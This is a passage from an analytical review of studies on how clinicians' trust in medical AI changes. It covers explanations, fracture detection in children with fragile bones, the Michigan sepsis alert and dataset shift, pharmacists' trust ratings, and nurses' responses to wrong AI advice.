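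Participants' trust ratings after each examination averaged 3.5 out of 5 among students and 3.0 among qualified radiographers, close to their final ratings. Most of the fall in trust described earlier therefore appears as soon as participants rated the AI on particular examinations. They may have lost trust quickly, but they gave their first rating before seeing any of the AI's work, so it could only express an opinion of AI in general, and part of the apparent fall may be due to the difference between the two questions.

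The readers' stated trust in the AI also fell, even though their accuracy over all examinations rose from 52.2% to 60.6% with its help. Both are possible because even a mediocre program can help readers who are often wrong themselves.

### Explanations as a safeguard

The argument for explanations is that they let clinicians reject an AI's answer when the reason for it is bad. But much of the evidence offered in support is about whether explanations make clinicians trust AI more. Mertz and colleagues found many studies in which physicians' trust increased when a system gave explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, reports a positive association between explanations and perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

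A safeguard should reduce trust when the AI is wrong, but an explanation that raises trust in every answer would also raise trust in the wrong ones. The introduction to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* mentions that good explanations might partly restore the trust a system loses by being unreliable, which would put patients at risk.

Better evidence for explanations comes from the medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw explanations with the AI's output reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw the output alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their sensitivity, the whole gain came from specificity, which would be about 77% with explanations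 and 68% without.

A gain of that kind makes sense, because a radiologist can check a highlighted spot but gets no such help with a lesion that the AI missed. Explanations may therefore protect against some commission errors but do little about omission errors, at least when the reader is skilled enough to judge the highlighted spot. But the result is an average over all the images, so it doesn't show that the radiologists rejected more of the AI's wrong answers. They may instead have accepted more of its right ones, as the physicians in Yi's experiment did.

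The evidence that explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice is no stronger outside radiology. A 2023 study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, says that clinical studies have not clearly shown this hoped-for benefit. It cites a test of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations failed to protect doctors from deliberately bad recommendations.

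Findings about heatmaps may not apply to other kinds of explanation. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three kinds for software that judges how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists said one kind helped them verify individual lesions, and it lowered their confidence in the AI when it exposed an error. However, it did not let them check the reasoning behind the overall stage. They most trusted a different kind because it resembled their own clinical reasoning, which is a reason to feel comfortable with a system but doesn't prove that it is right.

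The form of a language model's explanation seems to matter a good deal. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues in which radiologists got the best results when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions when it offered a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diseases. This may be because such a list gives the reader fewer claims to check against the image than step-by-step reasoning does. Physicians are used to drawing up these lists themselves, so a hospital that chose the format by their preference might easily pick the riskier one.

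Clinicians could also learn where a tool fails before they start using it. Gaube and colleagues propose a trial period with test cases selected to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. Rainey and colleagues want training to include cases that the AI got wrong, since manufacturers are unlikely to volunteer them. Unlike a heatmap, such a case comes with the right answer. A doctor who had seen the age-based model wrongly diagnose pneumonia in three 85-year-olds with healthy lungs would have reason to doubt the same diagnosis in a fourth 85-year-old.

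## Patients unlike the training data

Showing clinicians a tool's past mistakes prepares them only for known mistakes. Hospitals also treat patients with rare diseases, unusual anatomy or new infections, and often nobody has checked how the tool performs on these patients. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a 2026 review, describes such patients as routine in medicine and warns that AI systems tend to produce an answer even when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

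### Why no warning appears

Many systems attach to each answer a percentage that looks like a measure of how far to trust it. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a paper on software that identifies tumours from their DNA, explains that this percentage does not reliably show whether a sample resembles the training data. In rare instances, the software may give a high-confidence answer for a tumour of a type absent from that data.

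The arithmetic behind the percentage helps explain why. Suppose a program has learned three types of tumour and scores a sample 6, 1 and 0 against them. A common formula, softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The three figures always add up to 100%, and the program has no option for "none of these". A fourth type of tumour that shares one strong feature with the first may get the same scores and therefore the same 99.1%. The figure means only that the sample fits the first type much better than the other two.

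Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said the confidence level was one of the most important things for a chest X-ray system to show. The confidence level can help when a patient resembles those in the training data, but it may make a wrong answer more convincing when the patient does not.

The tool's past accuracy doesn't help much either. Suppose a hospital has checked a fracture detector on 20,000 X-rays and found it right on 92% of them. If 20 of those X-rays came from children with a rare bone disease, getting all 20 wrong instead of all 20 right would lower the overall figure by only 0.1 percentage points. A clinician's own experience with the tool also includes few such cases, so one failure on an unfamiliar kind of patient should lower her trust for such patients more than a failure on an ordinary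 patient would.

### A fracture detector and children with fragile bones

Osteogenesis imperfecta is a genetic condition that makes bones break easily and affects about one person in 10,000. After repeated fractures, the bones can look so unusual that doctors miss new breaks. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues tested a commercial fracture detector on 336 X-ray images of 48 children with the condition (*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, 2025). Its maker, Milvue, sells it for adults and children and had trained it on more than 600,000 X-rays, but not specifically for fragile bones.

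Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging marked the fractures without AI. At least eight weeks later, they marked the same images again with the AI's boxes displayed. Two senior radiologists, who could also consult earlier X-rays, had agreed on the right answers, a total of 206 fractures in 107 examinations.

| | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
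| Accuracy per examination | 74.8% | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity per examination | 86.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Specificity per examination | 57.1% | 76.5% | 88.8% |
| Sensitivity per fracture | 61.2% | 79.9% | 77.1% |

The AI did much worse than in an earlier study of 478 children, where its sensitivity was 93.6% and its specificity 84.6%. The unusual bones are probably part of the reason. But the earlier study took place in an emergency setting, while four-fifths of the fractures in this one were already healing, and healing fractures may be harder for the software to detect. Pauling and colleagues had no comparison group of children with ordinary bones.

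The radiologists still did better with this weak AI than without it, mainly because they had been marking too many fractures. Alone, they wrongly reported a fracture in about ten of the 42 examinations of patients who had none. With the AI they did so in about five, although the AI raised false alarms in 18. They evidently dismissed most of its false alarms, and often dropped a doubtful finding of their own when the AI drew no box around it. Practice may also have helped, since the session with AI always came second and no radiologist read the images twice without it.

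The last row of the table shows that the average radiologist missed about 47 of the 206 fractures with the AI, compared with 41 without it. Sensitivity per examination could still rise because an examination with a fracture counted as a success if the radiologist marked something on at least one of its images. A radiologist who found one of a child's three fractures therefore scored as well on that examination as one who found all three.

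### Withdrawing real fractures

Pauling and colleagues also counted how often the radiologists changed their answers between the two sessions. The table gives the average number of changes per radiologist, split by whether the new answer matched the AI's.

| Change in the second session | New answer matched the AI | New answer contradicted the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a false finding | 19.0 | 3.9 |
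| Added a real fracture | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Withdrew a real fracture | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| Added a false finding | 1.6 | 3.1 |

When a radiologist withdrew a finding in agreement with the AI, she was right in 19 of 35 cases, but when she added one in agreement with it, she was right almost nine times out of ten. The AI was therefore more reliable for catching fractures she had overlooked than for ruling out ones she had found.

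The study's abstract reports that 82.8% of the changes towards the AI's answer led to a correct result, but that figure counts whole images. When the changes are counted by fracture, 64% were correct.

The right-hand column includes changes that the AI cannot have prompted by example. Radiologists sometimes withdrew a real fracture even though the AI had marked it, presumably because people waver when they read an image twice. Comparing fractures the AI missed with those it marked can show whether a missing box made withdrawal more likely. The AI missed 80 fractures, so the average radiologist had initially found at most 80 of these. She withdrew 16, or at least 20% of those she had found. She had initially found about 165 fractures in all, so the AI had marked at least 85 of them. She withdrew nine of those, or at most about 10%.

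Radiologists were thus at least about twice as likely to withdraw a correct fracture finding when the AI had not marked it. This looks like automation bias, but the fractures that the AI missed may also have been the least obvious, and readers would have doubted those more anyway.

One image was a side view of a 15-year-old boy's left thigh, with a healing fracture high in the thigh bone and two fresh fractures, one on either side of the knee. Most of the radiologists initially found the healing fracture, and a few found the fresh ones. The AI marked none of the three. In the second session, some radiologists changed their answers on the two fresh fractures to "no fracture".

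A radiologist who did this but kept the healing fracture would still be correct on the examination by the most generous count. The fresh fractures probably matter more for the boy, because they are the most likely to need a cast or splint. The count by fracture is stricter, but it also weights fresh and nearly healed fractures equally.

The radiologists were still considerably independent. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven had disagreed with the AI when reading alone, and they were right in 76. Pauling and colleagues conclude that human oversight worked, but note that their readers had experience with children's X-rays. A junior doctor in an emergency department at night, who may never have seen a child with this disease, would have less reason to stick to her own answer.

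People working with an AI may not do better than the AI alone, even when patients are unlike its training data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested people on tasks outside medicine. With an AI's help, they did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but they still did not outperform the AI.

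### Telling doctors that a case is unusual

A system that can't be accurate on unfamiliar patients could at least display a warning. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians a mock-up of an AI that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and displayed alerts. Each alert had a short phrase describing what was unusual and a coloured box around the relevant information, green for high confidence and red for all other alerts. A longer version added details.

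| Alert | When it appeared | What the longer version added | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | The AI's confidence was 97–99% | A curve comparing this figure with the model's usual confidence | Everyone but one |
| Low confidence | Its confidence was 53–55%, where 50% means a pure guess | The same kind of curve | All four non-radiologists, but radiologists were divided |
| Unusual image | The X-ray appeared to show a child | Typical images from the training data | All four non-radiologists and one radiologist |
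| Unusual explanation | The saliency map highlighted areas outside the lungs | Typical saliency maps | Three non-radiologists; the least popular alert overall |

The alert about unusual images comes closest to a warning that a patient is unlike the training data. For example, models trained on adults may misread children. Four participants said the alert led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. One found it irritating and compared it to the AI "making an excuse for itself". Another said the displayed confidence already told them all they needed to know, but that assumption fails when a model reports high confidence for a patient unlike those in its training data.

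The wording also misled one doctor, who took the alert about an unusual explanation to mean that the AI had reached "some brilliant conclusion", when it was supposed to convey the opposite. The same alert made another doctor more confident in the AI, because it showed that the system could detect when its heatmap was probably in the wrong place. Such a doctor might rely less on that answer and more on the system's other answers, including those with no alert. That would be reasonable only if the system usually detects its own failures.

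Radensky and colleagues then ran an experiment with 33 radiologists, but tested only the high- and low-confidence alerts. Each radiologist judged nine X-rays using an AI with the alerts and nine using an AI without them, rating their suspicion from 1 to 7 before and after seeing the AI's output. The alerts did not significantly change how far the radiologists moved towards the right answer, whether or not the AI was correct. The radiologists also did not significantly prefer the AI with alerts.

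That is weak evidence against alerts, because they had little room to improve radiologists' answers in this experiment. Radiologists already had the right answer on seven of the eight X-rays with unusually high or low AI confidence before they saw any AI output. They could also see the confidence figure, so an alert flagging a figure such as 51% added little. The experiment did not include alerts about unfamiliar patients, which would tell radiologists something that the confidence figure does not.

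Other studies suggest that people do respond to displayed uncertainty. In an online study reported in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), potential users of health apps saw a score based on how closely the data resembled the training set. They trusted low-scoring results less and were less willing to act on them. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a similar effect among 28 health professionals assessing breast cancer cases. Low confidence scores reduced their trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and slowed their decisions. High scores raised their trust but also led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses, so a high score for a patient unlike the training data could be dangerous.

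### When the AI gives no answer

A system could also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers who evaluate this approach usually assume that the clinician will then decide as she would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, the condition used in the earlier experiment with biased models.

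Each clinician treated three patients on paper without AI and then six with it. For each patient, the AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the clinician chose which of the three to treat. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message expressed no opinion about the patient.

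The results below cover only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI, perhaps because some took the message to mean the patient did not have the disease. Undertreatment may be the more dangerous error here, since a patient with untreated pneumonia can die.

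The message itself may have changed the clinicians' decisions, as Jabbour and colleagues conclude. But every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or the mere presence of an AI could also have made them omit more treatments later. Random assignment allows a fair comparison only between showing and withholding the predictions, and omission rates were almost identical in those two conditions. It is safer to conclude that withholding bad predictions reduced unnecessary treatment but not missed treatment.

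Experience with decision support tools might help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, the rate of omitted treatment was 13 points higher when predictions were withheld than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was only two points higher. But the researchers did not design the experiment to compare these groups, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

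The results would probably be worse in a hospital, where a system has to predict which patients it will get wrong before their diagnoses are known. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They also withheld a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect system, but these made up only about 11% of the predictions withheld.

Alerting radiologists to patients unlike the training data is hard when such patients are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 10,000 X-rays come from unfamiliar patients, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the ordinary ones. It would correctly flag 45 X-rays and wrongly flag about 498. Only about one alert in 12 would concern an unfamiliar patient, and radiologists might soon learn to ignore them all. With a higher threshold for an alert, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss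 more unfamiliar patients.

To choose a good threshold, a hospital needs examples of the model's failures on its own patients. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which used scans from 73 sites in eight countries, explains that finding these examples by hand is slow, especially if the model rarely fails, and that the hospital may have to start again after an update. Alternatively, other models can check the first one as it works. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes such a system for software that detects bleeding in the brain. The system is meant to tell physicians how confident they can be in each prediction. Studies would still have to show that clinicians decide well once they know that the AI may be wrong, which they did not do when predictions were withheld.

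### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

A dataset shift occurs when a change in patients, equipment or practice makes a system's input data differ from its training data. The change may affect much of a hospital at once, rather than a single unfamiliar patient such as a child with fragile bones. The COVID-19 pandemic caused a dataset shift that affected a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital.

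The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health record company Epic supplied to many hospitals. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the hospital had to deactivate the model in April 2020 because of false alerts. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. For example, if 30 of 100 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis, and another 100 arrive with a fever caused only by the coronavirus, the share with sepsis falls from 30% to 15%. A model that still gives fever the same weight will raise more false alerts.

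According to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the hospital acted after nurses reported too many alerts, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's clinical AI governance committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision. The letter says that the committee chose to "decommission" the model, while Wong and colleagues say that the university "paused" the alerts. Neither source describes what happened to the alerts later.

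Wong and colleagues checked the nurses' impression against records from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of that rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. If the number of alerts had not changed, the share would still have risen to 14%.

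These figures show that alerts increased, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy during the pandemic, so it is unclear whether more of the alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were deteriorating. Wong and colleagues also note that many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert could have prompted the wrong treatment.

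### What the nurses could not have noticed

The model had a more serious weakness even before the pandemic. Michigan researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already spotted. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, so only 12 of every 100 patients the model flagged had sepsis.

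DHInsights treats these results and the pandemic as a single case of dataset shift, but the test data came from before the pandemic. The tool was therefore already performing poorly when its alerts surged in 2020. Michigan's patients may always have differed from the patients Epic used to develop the model, or the model may never have been very good.

As with marks on a mammogram, staff can check an alert that appears but have little reason to notice one that is missing. Nurses could therefore report within weeks that there were too many alerts, but measuring how many cases the model missed took a study of tens of thousands of hospital stays. A department that revises its trust only after complaints will hear much more about false alarms than about missed cases.

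Neither the letter nor the study of alert numbers measured how much Michigan's nurses and doctors trusted the alert, before or after the hospital turned it off. The nurses reported too many alerts, which could reflect anything from mild annoyance to complete distrust. It is also unknown whether the experience made them more suspicious of other AI tools.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes interviews with 21 leaders at 15 American medical centres, who reported more distrust and confusion about machine-learning sepsis tools than about simple rule-based ones. In *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, a systematic review, someone who had helped introduce a machine-learning sepsis tool complained that it flagged patients only after they met the criteria for severe sepsis, and concluded, "I'm not so convinced it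 was predictive." This resembles the Michigan finding that the model rarely identified cases before the staff did. Neither source covers how trust changes after a hospital withdraws a tool.

Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians and committees to share the work of detecting dataset shift. Clinicians should report when the model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, or when their patients or working methods have changed. The committee should monitor accuracy, make reporting easy and tell whoever raised a concern how it responded. This feedback could affect trust as much as safety, because a nurse who hears nothing back may start ignoring the model's alerts. The scheme also depends on clinicians continuing to form their own judgement, which automation bias weakens.

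The causes they list are often much less visible than a pandemic. One model for predicting hip fractures relied on which X-ray scanner and technician had produced the image, so new equipment could have disrupted its predictions. A routine update to the health records might change the definition of a variable that a model uses. When a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests, and a model developed on sicker patients will then be used on a different population.

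Some shifts are too slow for anyone on a ward to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms in the later group than in the earlier one. If the decline was steady over those nine years, false alarms increased by less than one per 100 patients each year. No nurse would report so small a change, so the committee would have to find it by regularly comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes.

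## Pharmacists' trust measured after every AI answer

In experiments by other researchers at the University of Michigan, pharmacists rated their trust in an AI after every answer it gave. These ratings measured changes in trust directly, which the studies of the university's sepsis alert did not do.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had first tried the method on 75 ordinary volunteers in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. The volunteers were asked to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with recommendations from an automated aid. After each of 40 trials, they learned whether their final answer was right and marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between two consecutive ratings shows how much the latest answer changed their trust.

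A right recommendation raised trust by one or two points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by four or five. When a participant had the right answer and the aid recommended a wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own.

### Checking a filled bottle

Before a prescription leaves the pharmacy, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the bottle are the ones prescribed. In the Michigan experiments, pharmacists did this on a screen by comparing a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference picture of the drug and clicking "accept" or "reject". An AI trained on about 433,000 photographs from a mail-order pharmacy identified the pills and showed whether their imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a pill) matched the prescription. Four green boxes meant the pharmacist should accept the bottle. The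 display follows the mental checklist that pharmacists described in the focus groups for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*.

The AI could make two kinds of error. If it approves a wrongly filled bottle and the pharmacist agrees, a patient goes home with the wrong drug. How serious that is depends on the drugs. If it rejects a correctly filled bottle, the pharmacist has to check again or refill it, which wastes time but does not directly endanger anyone.

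### Showing how sure the AI is

In the first experiment, 30 pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with the AI and 100 without it. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) gave half of the pharmacists an extra display. (Jin Yong Kim, the lead author, is not the Kim of the aneurysm experiment.) The AI made 50 predictions for each photograph, and the display plotted their probabilities. A single green bar meant consistently high confidence, and a spread of colours meant uncertainty.

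The AI gave the right advice on 82 of the 100 bottles. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned whether it was filled correctly and whether they had decided correctly, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Unlike the readers in the mammography experiments, they knew about every error when they gave their ratings.

| AI's advice | Bottles out of 100 | Trust without the uncertainty plot | Trust with the plot |
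|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a correctly filled bottle | 60 | Rose | Rose more |
| Rejected a wrongly filled bottle | 22 | Rose | Fell |
| Rejected a correctly filled bottle | 16 | Fell | Fell about equally |
| Approved a wrongly filled bottle | 2 | Fell | Fell more |

The plot made trust fall further after the dangerous kind of error, probably because the AI had appeared very confident. But each pharmacist saw only two such errors, and everyone saw the bottles in the same order, so those two bottles or whatever came just before them could have affected the result.

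The second row is more surprising, because pharmacists with the plot trusted the AI less after it had correctly caught a wrong drug. In 16 of the 22 cases, the plot showed mixed colours. One pharmacist said that some red in the plot "made me double check and decreased my confidence for sure". Double-checking is sensible when the AI's output is uncertain, but these pharmacists also trusted the AI less for showing uncertainty about a bottle it was right to reject.

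Trust at the end was nevertheless higher with the plot, perhaps because most bottles were correctly filled and came with a reassuring green bar. This result is fragile because it depends on a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. Kim and colleagues got a p-value of 0.04, but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 with the plot and 70.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

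### How strongly one rating depends on the last

The plot also made trust less stable, which the researchers measured by autocorrelation, the correlation between a series of ratings and the same series shifted by one or more places. Suppose a pharmacist gives the ratings 60, 60, 60, 80, 80, 80. Their average is 70, and they differ from it by −10, −10, −10, 10, 10 and 10. Multiplying each difference by the next gives 100, 100, −100, 100 and 100, which add up to 300. Dividing by the sum of the squared differences, 600, gives an autocorrelation of 0.5. The same ratings in the order 60, 80, 60, 80, 60, 80 give −0.83.

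The first pharmacist's latest rating predicts her next one fairly well but not the one after that, because the autocorrelation between ratings two places apart is zero. The real ratings also became less alike as the gap between them grew, and at any given gap they tended to be less alike with the uncertainty plot than without it.

Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage, since pharmacists seemed to rely less on earlier bottles and more on the information in front of them. But the pharmacists may have been rating the latest answer rather than the AI. A pharmacist who gives 90 after a right answer, 40 after a wrong one and 90 after another right one may have the same opinion of the system throughout. Asking a single question 100 times can't distinguish such ratings from real changes in trust.

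### What the same pharmacists did

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions from this experiment in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. The table shows how often the pharmacists were right.

| AI's advice | No AI | AI without the plot | AI with the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a correctly filled bottle | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
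| Rejected a wrongly filled bottle | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Rejected a correctly filled bottle | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Approved a wrongly filled bottle | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty plot protects against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. That rests on the last row, where each group of 15 pharmacists made only 30 decisions. The gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions. The effect of wrong rejections is much better established, with 240 decisions in each group. Pharmacists rejected about 5% of correctly filled bottles on their own, but 14% to 19% when the AI told them to. (The bottles they checked without AI were different ones, so the comparison is not exact.)

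Pharmacists who saw the plot ended with more trust in the AI but followed its advice slightly less often, on about 80 bottles out of 100, compared with about 83 for those without the plot. These averages weight each row by its number of bottles.

The pharmacists looked longer at the two photographs when the AI was wrong, according to eye-tracking data from the same experiment, reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They had noticed that something needed checking before anyone told them the answer, so they were not simply obeying bad advice.

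### Contradicting the pharmacist

The second experiment tested when the AI should give its advice. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, had 50 pharmacists check 100 bottles with the AI's boxes on the screen from the start. For another 100, the pharmacists decided first and saw a message prompting them to confirm or change their answer only if the AI disagreed. They checked a further 100 without AI, and the order of the three blocks varied.

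The AI's normal accuracy is 98.5%, but the researchers lowered it to 79% by selecting more photographs it misidentified. They did not alter its answers, so the errors were the AI's own. In 93% of these errors, it confused pills of the same colour and shape.

| AI's advice | Average change in trust, advice shown from the start | Average change in trust, AI intervened only to disagree |
|---|---|---|
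| Approved a correctly filled bottle | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rejected a wrongly filled bottle | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Rejected a correctly filled bottle | −16.0 | −17.8 |
| Approved a wrongly filled bottle | −12.8 | −9.6 |

Trust fell most, by about 18 points, when a pharmacist had rightly accepted a bottle and the AI interrupted to challenge her. It fell by only about 11 points when a pharmacist had wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle and the AI silently made the same mistake, though this happened fewer than 30 times. Trust rose by less than three points when a pharmacist had accepted a wrong drug and the AI stopped her, possibly sparing a patient harm.

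The experiment cannot separate two possible causes of the 18-point fall, because the AI interrupted whenever it disagreed and only then. A pharmacist may have resented being wrongly told she had made a mistake, or having to stop and answer again. Researchers could separate the two by also interrupting her to confirm agreement, or by displaying disagreements without requiring a response. In the other block, the AI's wrong rejections appeared on the screen without interrupting anyone, and trust still fell by 16 points. The comparison is rough, but interruption probably accounts for only a small part of the loss.

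Kim and colleagues also report that trust changed much more after interventions than after advice shown from the start, by an average of 15.4 points compared with 5.9. Most of that difference arises because the AI was wrong in about 81% of interventions, but on only about 18% of bottles in the other block. Interventions occurred when the AI disagreed with the pharmacists, who were usually right.

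### Which error costs more trust

In the first experiment, trust fell more when the AI wrongly approved a bottle than when it wrongly rejected one, and the reverse was true in the second. But the difference in the first experiment was clear only with the uncertainty plot, which showed a confident green bar for a wrong approval. Without the plot, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The second experiment used the boxes without that plot, so the results are more compatible than they look.

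The table in the second paper probably swaps two counts. It lists about 800 ratings for wrong approvals and fewer than 100 for wrong rejections in each block, but the study design would produce roughly the reverse. The narrow margin of error around the 16-point fall also fits about 800 ratings. If the counts are swapped, the figures for wrong approvals, the dangerous error, are less certain than those for wrong rejections.

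Research outside medicine has often found that false alarms damage trust more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of these studies used difficult tasks, and that the result may not hold when people are fully aware of the misses. The Michigan pharmacists learned of every miss, but in a real pharmacy, as in mammography, they would usually find out about false alarms and seldom about misses.

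### Whether trust recovered

Kim and colleagues found that each further error changed trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so after 20 errors, another error changed it by about eight points less than the first had. The pharmacists may have been settling on an opinion of the AI, or their trust may already have been so low that it had less room to fall. The study did not test how long trust took to recover after an error.

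The averages cannot describe all the ratings. Taken at face value, they mean that about eight right answers make up for one wrong rejection. In a block of 100 bottles, 79 right answers at about two points each would then add roughly 160 points, and 21 wrong ones at about 15 points each would remove more than 300. Trust would fall by over 150 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at zero.

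The likely explanation is that the researchers excluded changes more than three standard deviations from the mean. Judging by the number of ratings they report, about 3% of the changes are missing. If most of these were jumps of around 50 points back up after an error, the sums would balance. Some pharmacists may have given the AI a very low rating for a mistake and restored their old rating a bottle or two later. Recovery would then be faster than the averages suggest, and the imbalance between losses and gains would be smaller.

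### Nurses and advice of uneven quality

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study with a different kind of rating, which gives some idea of how trust changes before people know whether the advice was right. The researchers recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short, invented patient cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. The recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on seven-point scales for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was correct only after rating it.

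Half the participants worked through one series of cases and half through another. Both series began with four correct recommendations, followed by two wrong ones.

| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| First case (right advice) | 5.04 | 4.80 |
| Fifth case (first wrong advice) | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| Last case | 3.21 | 4.32 |

The AI had been right every time before the fifth case, so the sharp drop in trust there can't be a reaction to a known failure. Participants may have found something implausible in the advice, or the case itself may have made them doubtful. Across all cases, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, after adjustment for other factors.

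The later ratings do reflect experience, but the two series diverged. Trust kept drifting down in series A, by about 1.1 points over the whole sequence after allowing for which recommendations were wrong, but showed no clear trend in series B. The series had different patients and a different order of right and wrong advice after the eighth case, and only series B had a 45-second time limit, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Trust may not follow a typical path after an AI starts making mistakes.

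Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the right ones, so their doubts affected their decisions, but not enough. They also kept using the AI. At the seventeenth case, when both series returned to right advice, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it. Continuing to use the AI was reasonable even though it was wrong more often than right. By the study's scoring, participants chose correctly in 66% of cases, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been correct in 52%.

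Choudhury and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the behaviour of such a small group. Nurses do not usually make all of these diagnoses themselves. The researchers based the cases on a 2010 textbook, and one physician reviewed them. They also counted 50 unanswered decisions as rejections.

### Rare errors and later decisions

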